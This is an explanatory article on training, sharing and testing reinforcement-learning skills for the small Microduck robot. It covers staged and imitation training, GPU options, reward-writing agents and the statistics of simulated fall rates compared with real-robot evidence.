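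Training in stages gets around this. A community member built a backflip for the simulated Microduck from five stages. Each stage sets an easier goal than the whole flip and starts from the weights the previous stage produced. For example, an early stage could reward pushing off the floor, a later one turning backwards, and the last landing on both feet. The developer has to keep rewarding the earlier abilities, or the duck may lose them while it learns the next one.

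A real backflip would be much harder. If the duck rose 5 cm, it would be in the air for only about 0.2 seconds, so it would have to spin at five turns per second. Singh and Makhabel found that Microduck's servos are too weak for it to jump, so a flip in a simulator is weak evidence that the real robot can do one.

The other method is to imitate a *reference motion*, usually an animation or a recording. An animator moves a digital model of the duck through a dance, and the software saves the joint angles at every frame. A two-second dance at 50 frames per second gives 1,400 target angles for the 14 joints. The reward measures how closely the simulated duck follows these angles, much as the bow's reward compares the duck with its target pose. Developers usually also compare speeds, foot positions and trunk position, because a duck lying on its back could match all the joint angles.

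The animation doesn't have to obey physics exactly. An animator may let the duck lean too far or move a leg faster than its servo can. The policy learns to stay close to the animation without falling, which produces a movement the simulated robot can perform. Disney's engineers used animated motions this way for their BDX droids.

Imitation also makes the difficult parts easier to practise. The training program can start some ducks halfway through the animation, so they can learn the landing before any of them has learned to take off. But someone has to make a good animation first. Training in stages doesn't need an animation, but the developer has to invent a reward for every stage.

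Many of the community's new movements exist only in simulation. RemiFabre's one-legged balance has never run on a real robot. Neither has the policy in *microduck swing*, which makes the duck move on a playground swing and would need a special seat, 38 cm cords and a rigid frame. Harness Duck's policy collection, *MicroDuck ONNX policies*, lists a "happy hop" as a simulation-only candidate. HannesVonEssen trained a simulated duck to run with commands of up to 2.2 m/s and tells owners not to start at that speed on a real one. The first customers were not due to receive their robots until shortly before Christmas 2026, so most of these developers have probably had no duck to test on.

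### Training without a suitable graphics card

Pollen's training code needs an Nvidia graphics card. Duck Together trained its walk on an Nvidia RTX 5090 in just under two hours. An owner without an Nvidia card has several alternatives.

**Hugging Face Jobs** rents out computers by the minute. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* lists single graphics cards from $0.40 an hour for an old Nvidia T4 to $5 for an H200. The RTX PRO 6000, which is from the same generation as the RTX 5090, costs $2.75 an hour. If it trains as fast as the 5090, a run like Duck Together's would cost about $5.50. The T4 would be cheaper only if it took less than about seven times as long as the RTX PRO 6000.

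Jobs stop after 30 minutes unless the owner sets a longer limit. At Duck Together's speed, 30 minutes is enough for only about 1,500 of the 6,000 iterations. The rented computer's disk is also temporary, so the training program should save its checkpoints somewhere else during the run. The service can handle a full run, such as the one that produced neil-jo's *microduck walk*. *Microduck flat-walking PPO* instead used Colab, a Google service that provides graphics cards through a web browser.

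Nvidia's **Jetson boards** are small computers with a built-in graphics processor. Seeed Studio's *Deploy the Microduck RL Environment on Jetson* shows the official training task with 4,096 simulated ducks on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. For boards with 8 GB, Seeed advises starting with 1,024. Seeed sells computers built around these boards, so it has an interest in promoting this option.

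A Jetson is much slower than a large graphics card. The Orin NX has 1,024 processing cores, compared with 21,760 in an RTX 5090. If speed depended only on the number of cores, Duck Together's two-hour run would take 42 hours on a Jetson. The split needed only a twelfth as much practice, so it would take about three and a half hours. These rough estimates suggest that a Jetson is practical for simple movements but tedious for anything that needs many attempts.

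Pollen's framework doesn't support training on a Mac's graphics processor. The independent project microduck-lab lets Mac owners train anyway, but warns that its policies should not be loaded straight onto a robot. That is good advice for any separate training program, because small differences in the motor model, delays or input scaling can change how a policy behaves on the real duck. Before using the real duck, an owner can test the policy in Pollen's simulator with simulated weak batteries, gear backlash and pushes. If the simulated duck falls, the policy needs more training with the official code.

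For most owners without an Nvidia card, renting one is the best choice. Even ten failed two-hour runs would cost about $55, far less than a new computer.

### Publishing and installing a policy

Owners can also install policies that other people have trained. For example, they can download neil-jo's polite-bow to the robot with one typed command and run it with another.

A gait has no natural end, so apirrone's policy for walking on a basketball replaces the policy in one of the robot's existing slots, such as the walking slot. The policy receives no measurement of the ball's position, so it has to balance using the tilt of the body and the movement of the joints.

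Owners don't need to publish a policy of their own to use it, since they can name the file in the robot's configuration.

Each published policy comes with a *manifest*, a small file that describes it in a standard format. Other owners can learn from the descriptions of the bow and the basketball walk whether each movement ends by itself, how long it takes, and which version of the training code produced it. The version consists of the repository (where the code is stored), the branch (a line of development within it) and the commit (an identifier for one exact state of the code).

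This record is not always enough to retrain a skill. neil-jo exported the bow from a copy of the code with changes missing from the recorded commit. The same commit appears in neil-jo's walking policy and in *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, so it almost certainly contains Pollen's ordinary code without the bow. Other people can run the bow, but they can't retrain it from that commit alone. HannesVonEssen's running policy has a similar problem because its training code is in a private repository.

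Pollen Robotics hopes people will share behaviours together with the environments and training recipes needed to reproduce them. Duck Together comes closer to this by publishing its final checkpoint, training settings and a list of its changes to Pollen's code. Another developer could use these to continue training the walk or find out why it follows speed commands poorly.

### Whether beginners can do it

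According to its press kit, Pollen aims to make building AI on real hardware "as approachable as running a model". Delangue told Fried that Microduck is the first affordable robot that people can teach through reinforcement learning. Open Duck Mini is a reasonable counterexample, although its owners have to build it first. Whether a beginner can teach Microduck depends on what they want to do.

Driving the robot should be easy, because it takes only the included game controller.

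Retraining an existing skill is harder, but it needs little understanding of robotics. Pollen promises on its product page that owners can retrain every behaviour on their own machine. With Seeed Studio's guide, they install the software, then run one command to start training and another to export the result. They don't have to change the reward. A patient beginner who can follow instructions in a terminal could probably do this in a weekend. Fixing problems is harder, such as when the graphics card runs out of memory or an update breaks the installation.

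Designing a new reward takes much more skill. In the bow example, the developer has to choose a pose that the duck can hold, write the movement in code, and notice when a bad bow gets a good score. Seeed Studio, which wrote the guide, gave up on one movement and chose an easier one. A beginner can copy the split and change a few angles, but a movement with no similar template calls for programming experience and some knowledge of mechanics.

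The claim holds for driving and is plausible for retraining, but it is too optimistic for new movements, at least for people who work without help. No one seems to have published a study of beginners using Microduck.

### What AI can take over

AI coding agents make the programming much easier. Hugging Face's *Introducing the agentic robotics appstore for 10,000 Reachy Minis* (2026) presents a toolkit for Reachy Mini that lets an owner describe a behaviour in plain English. An agent then writes the program, tests it and sends it to the robot. These programs mostly combine things Reachy Mini can already do, such as waving when the camera detects a person. Teaching Microduck to bow also requires a new reward and a training run.

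A current coding agent can also copy the ground-pick file, add the new pose, register the task, run the short trial, fix the errors and start a job on a rented graphics card. The owner no longer needs to know the programming language, but still has to check that the result is a proper bow.

AI can also help to write the reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5. It works like this:

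1. The model divides an instruction into smaller tasks. For example, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, touch it and push it to a target.
2. The model writes several rewards as computer code.
3. The system trains a separate policy with each reward.
4. The model watches videos of the policies, scores each part of the task and describes what went wrong.
5. It revises the best reward, and the process repeats for five rounds.

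On 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm, the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time and did much better than policies trained with the benchmarks' standard, human-written rewards. On four harder humanoid tasks, the standard rewards mostly failed. An expert who adjusted the standard rewards for each task might have done better.

An older method called Eureka had a similar success rate on the humanoid tasks, but one of its policies threw the package to the target instead of pushing it. Eureka also uses a language model to write rewards, but it improves them using only numbers from training. Those numbers may not show how the package was moved, because it ends up in the right place either way, just as a squat and a bow both lower the head. The new system uses videos, which show the difference, and its policies followed the instructions more closely. In the journal version, Lee and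 colleagues note that Eureka had a higher success rate on some tasks.

Another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged how well the policies in these experiments followed the instructions, so its mistakes could affect the comparison. All the tasks were also in simulation, and none used Microduck. Even with these limits, language models can clearly write useful rewards, and a slow bow is probably easier than a sequence of whole-body tasks on a humanoid.

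This kind of search needs more computing than one training run. For each humanoid task, the system trained eight policies in each of five rounds, or 40 in total. If training a Microduck to bow took half an hour on a card that costs $2.75 an hour, 40 attempts would cost $55, not counting the language model. An owner could spend much less by watching each result and asking an agent to fix one problem at a time.

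The agent would still need evidence from the real robot. If the bow works in simulation but the robot tips forwards, the owner can film the fall and save the joint angles. The agent can then use the video and angles to check whether the servos lagged behind their targets, or whether they kept up but the robot still leaned too far.

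## What the tests show so far

Nearly all the published measurements of Microduck come from the simulator. Developers have counted falls, measured walking speeds and sent a simulated duck through a maze. These tests are good for comparing policies, but they can't show how often a real duck falls over.

### Falls on rough ground

The most informative test compares how often walking policies fall on rough ground in simulation. RemiFabre reports in *rough-walk-e* that alpha_walking, the policy that ships with the robot, fell in 32 of 110 trials. His retrained version, rough-walk-e, fell in 14, and another policy he trained, rough-walk-g, fell in 12.

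He made rough-walk-e by training alpha_walking, which already had about 10,000 iterations of training, for another 800 on grid tiles, small stairs, rubble and slopes. At Duck Together's pace, the extra training takes about 16 minutes. He trained rough-walk-g from random weights for 3,300 iterations on rough terrain.

Luck affects counts like these, and another 110 trials would give slightly different numbers. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate which fall rates are compatible with a count:

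$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of trials that ended in a fall, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range.

| Policy | Falls | Fall rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha_walking | 32 of 110 | 29% | 21% to 38% |
| rough-walk-e | 14 of 110 | 13% | 8% to 20% |
| rough-walk-g | 12 of 110 | 11% | 6% to 18% |

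Both retrained policies fall less often than alpha_walking in this test. The fall rate is 16 percentage points lower for rough-walk-e (95% range 6 to 27) and 18 points lower for rough-walk-g (95% range 8 to 28). If rough-walk-e and alpha_walking were equally likely to fall, a gap as large as the one between them would turn up in only about three of every 1,000 comparisons.

The difference between the two retrained policies is only 2 points, and it could easily be luck. The range runs from 10 points in favour of rough-walk-g to 7 points in favour of rough-walk-e. It would take around 5,000 trials of each policy to tell fall rates of 13% and 11% apart reliably. That sounds like a lot, but at the speed that Al-Hafez and colleagues measured for mjlab, 5,000 ten-second walks take about ten seconds. (Rough terrain would slow this down somewhat.)

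These ranges assume that the trials were independent, but RemiFabre gives only the totals, which don't show whether they were. If he repeated a few obstacles many times, several of the falls could be the same mistake on the same step. The advantage of rough-walk-e would still be clear if the 110 trials held as much information as 50 independent ones, but not if they held only as much as 40.

The test also apparently used the same kinds of terrain as the retraining. That makes it a fair check of whether the extra training worked, but weaker evidence of how the robot would handle a gravel path or a thick rug. RemiFabre doesn't seem to be an outside tester either, since his code is on a branch of Pollen's repository and he logged the training runs under Pollen's name.

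### What the fall count leaves out

A policy can fail to cross rubble without that counting as a fall. Rough-walk-e steps in place when the bumps are about 2 cm or more, and rough-walk-g stalls at about 1.5 cm.

RemiFabre's notes on the two policies give these other results, all from simulation:

| | alpha_walking | rough-walk-e | rough-walk-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power on a flat floor | 1.03 W | 1.02 W | 1.21 W |
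| Turning rate when told 1.0 radian per second | Above 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Slopes | Fails at 6° to 9° | Crosses 6° to 9° | Survived 9° |
| Stairs | No limit given | Falls when descending steps of 2 cm or more | Survived 2 cm steps |
| Rubble | Fails at ±1.3 cm | Crosses ±1.3 cm | Stalls at about 1.5 cm |

At these rates, rough-walk-e needs almost eight seconds to turn around and rough-walk-g needs almost eleven. A duck that turned as commanded would need about three. The shortfall in rough-walk-e is at least predictable, because at a command of 0.5 radians per second it turns at 0.22, which is also a little over 40% of the command. A steering program could compensate by commanding more than twice the intended rate, up to the command limit of 1.0 radians per second.

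The extra 0.18 W that rough-walk-g uses should have little effect on battery life, since the whole robot draws about 19 W on average. The heat may matter more, and RemiFabre advises owners to watch the servo temperature when using this policy for long periods.

A 2 cm step is 8% of Microduck's height, like a 14 cm step for an adult. A door threshold or the edge of a thick rug is about 2 cm high. None of these policies would enable Microduck to climb an ordinary staircase.

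Neither retrained policy had run on a real Microduck when RemiFabre published them. He considers rough-walk-g riskier because it has a completely new gait, while rough-walk-e is a modified version of the one Pollen ships. Even a clear difference in simulation may not carry over to hardware, as Lupu and colleagues found with their four-legged robot.

### Success at half the commanded speed

*Microduck flat-walking PPO* reports a simulated test of a walking policy that the developer trained with Pollen's code. The developer set the commanded speed to 0.5 m/s and ran the policy ten times for eight seconds each, with a different random seed every time. The 100% success rate means only that the duck never fell. It averaged 0.258 m/s, about half the commanded speed, with individual runs averaging between 0.221 and 0.295 m/s.

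"Success" in this test means only that the episode didn't end early, as it does after a fall. A duck that stood still for eight seconds would also have succeeded. If success had required a speed within 20% of the commanded speed, none of the ten runs would have succeeded.

Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional falls. By the Wilson formula, no falls in ten attempts is compatible with a fall rate as high as 28%, and the ten runs total only 80 seconds of walking. Duck Together's training episodes for the same task averaged 920 steps, which suggests that longer walks sometimes end in a fall. If the time limit was 1,000 steps and falls were equally likely at every moment, roughly one episode in six ended in a fall. However, training is harder than this test because the program adds random noise to every action.

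All ten test runs used the same policy, which the developer had trained once, so they show only how well that policy handles ten random starts. Measuring how reliably Pollen's training recipe produces a good policy would take several training runs with different seeds.

The policy had probably not trained at speeds as high as 0.5 m/s. RemiFabre describes rough-walk-e, which trained on forward speeds up to 0.4 m/s, as having the same command scheme as alpha_walking. HannesVonEssen also gives 0.4 m/s as Microduck's normal walking speed. But the description of the ten-run test doesn't give the policy's training range, which a developer can easily change.

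Even if the limit was 0.4 m/s, it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because 0.258 m/s is only 65% of that. The generous reward for walking too slowly, described earlier, could explain some of the rest. The policy file is public, so anyone could investigate this by testing the same policy at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s.

Singh and Makhabel found that their simulated duck stood in place when told to walk slower than about 0.15 m/s, so they raised any forward or backward command under 0.20 m/s to 0.25 m/s.

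HannesVonEssen's running policy also keeps the robot upright without reliably doing what the owner wants. More than 99% of 512 simulated ducks stayed up for ten seconds, running at an average of 1.65 m/s. But by the end, they were facing an average of 60 degrees away from the intended direction. A duck covers about 16 metres in that time, so on most real floors it would run into a wall.

### A maze, a microphone and a puzzling reward

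Singh and Makhabel tested whether a walking policy could follow commands from other software. They built a simulated S-shaped maze, 2 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, with corridors about 40 cm across. A navigation program received the distance to the nearest wall in each of eight directions, and the direction and distance of the exit. It then sent the walking policy commands for how fast to walk and turn. The walking policy had trained only on open slopes.

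The duck got through the maze in all seven runs, in an average of 43.3 seconds. According to the paper's abstract, these times came from a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the results table lists them under a simpler, hand-written program. The trained policy also completed all seven runs, though the table gives no times for it. Seven successes in seven runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 65%.

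The fastest run took 12.2 seconds, which is also strange because the paper's estimate for the shortest route is about 16 seconds at 0.3 m/s. Either the duck walked faster than that, it found a shorter route, or one of the numbers is wrong.

A real Microduck couldn't repeat this test without changes, because the simulator supplied the exact distances to the walls. The robot would have to estimate those distances from its camera or forward-facing depth sensor, and also estimate its position relative to the exit.

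The same researchers let people steer the simulated duck by voice. A small language model turned the spoken words into a speed and a turning rate. It interpreted 88% of commands correctly, and the duck started to move 2.6 seconds after the person stopped speaking. The paper gives a success rate of 73% for the whole process. This is close to the product of the success rates for recording (93%), transcription (90%) and interpretation (88%), so it may have been calculated from them rather than measured in complete attempts.

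Singh and Makhabel's most relevant experiment for sim-to-real transfer compares training with and without domain randomisation. Without it, the total reward fell by 22%, from 6.96 to 5.45. They argue that the policy trained without randomisation would fail on a real robot. That may well be true, but they measured the reward in simulation and never tried either policy on hardware. They also seem to have trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

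Another problem is that the total reward is clearly a poor guide to how well these ducks walk. In the reward breakdown, the standard policy earned only 0.01 for alternating its feet, while the three versions with something removed earned between 0.86 and 1.05. Its average terrain level was 0.00, which would normally mean that the ducks never got past the easiest slopes. The standard policy may have earned much of its reward by staying upright and barely walking, but this isn't certain, because the paper also includes a plot of a normal gait with alternating steps.

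Another result from Singh and Makhabel supports this. When they removed the penalties for veering off course, the total reward rose by 4%, but the duck drifted sideways on slopes.

### Evidence from real robots

Pollen Robotics has shown Microduck working on real hardware, but only in videos. Its product page has a 51-second launch film and short clips of the robot skating, recovering its balance and picking things up. On the same page, Pollen describes the transfer from simulation as "sim2real that works". Its launch post shows the same learned behaviour side by side in the simulator and on the real robot.

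These videos are good evidence that the skills can work on a real Microduck. They rule out the worst kind of sim-to-real failure, like the bicycle robot's immediate fall.

But a film can't show how often a skill works, because the makers choose which attempt to publish. If Microduck got up from only 20% of its falls, Pollen would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one good clip from ten filmed attempts. That clip could look exactly like one of a robot that gets up 95% of the time.

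The side-by-side clip is more useful than an ordinary demonstration because viewers can compare the timing and posture of the real and simulated ducks. But a real duck can look very similar to the simulated one and still be much closer to falling. The clip would be stronger evidence if Pollen also published the joint angles from both ducks and explained how it chose which attempt to show.

Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Popular Science attributes its descriptions of skating, kicking and picking up objects to promotional videos. In *Forget Disney’s BDX Droid*, TechRadar writes that the robot "appears to arrive with surprising mobility, balance, and personality", which is a first impression, not a test result.

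As of early December 2026, there seem to be no independent hands-on reviews of Microduck and no published success rates for getting up, grasping or skating on a real robot. The first customers were still waiting for their robots, but Pollen has had working ones since before the launch and could have published its own results. Pollen says Microduck gets up from "many common falls" but doesn't specify which falls or how many attempts fail.

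The walking policy probably transfers well enough for ordinary use on a flat floor. Pollen has filmed it on real robots, its training includes many of the known differences between simulation and reality, and similar methods work on other legged robots. Picking things up is less certain to transfer, because the beak has to reach the right place and the policy gets no sensor data about the object. Skating depends heavily on the floor and the wheels, and one successful clip doesn't show how well the robot would skate on a different floor.

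### What a stronger test looks like

ToddlerBot, a small humanoid from Stanford University, has more useful hardware results. Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *ToddlerBot* (2025). The robot is 56 cm tall, weighs 3.4 kg and costs under $6,000 to build. Like Microduck, it uses Dynamixel servos and walks with a policy trained in simulation.

The researchers ran the real robot until it failed. Its longest walk without a fall lasted 19 minutes. It survived up to seven falls before a part broke, and the repair took 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly. These numbers are much more useful to a buyer than a video, but they come from the robot's own makers, and 19 minutes is its best result, not its average.

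Berkeley Humanoid Lite is another relatively cheap robot, with 3D-printed gearboxes and parts that cost less than $5,000 in total. Chi, Liao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a walking policy trained in simulation could run on the real robot without further training, so cheap gears don't rule out successful transfer. But both robots cost far more than the $399 Microduck, which has smaller servos, so their results may not apply to it.

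Microduck's size makes it easy to test. To test how reliably it gets up, an owner could lay the duck on its back, front, left side and right side, 25 times each, and count how often it stands within ten seconds. The 100 attempts would take perhaps half an hour, including resets, so one battery should be enough. If the duck got up 95 times, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be 89% to 98%.

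Dividing the 100 attempts among five ducks would be better than making them all with one. Servos and sensors vary, so a single well-built duck could give an excellent result that other owners wouldn't get.

A tester would measure transfer directly by giving the real and simulated ducks the same command and comparing what they do. If the simulated duck walks at 0.30 m/s, it covers 2 metres in 6.7 seconds. A real duck that takes 8.3 seconds is walking at 0.24 m/s, or 80% of the simulated speed. This test needs only tape on the floor and a phone. The robot can also measure its own joint angles, which would help show whether weak servos or slipping feet caused the difference.

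For grasping, the tester should record each object's weight and position and count a success only if the duck lifts the object and stays upright. For skating, the useful measures would be the distance between falls and how closely the duck follows steering commands, both tested on at least two kinds of floor.

The rough-ground policies should also be tested on a real robot. RemiFabre suggests that owners start rough-walk-e on a flat floor, then try the edge of a doormat and finally a gentle ramp. If real fall rates matched those in simulation, about 90 trials each of rough-walk-e and alpha_walking would usually be enough to confirm that rough-walk-e falls less often. The tester should switch between the two policies every few trials. Otherwise, the second policy would run with warmer servos and an emptier battery, and might fall more often for that reason alone.
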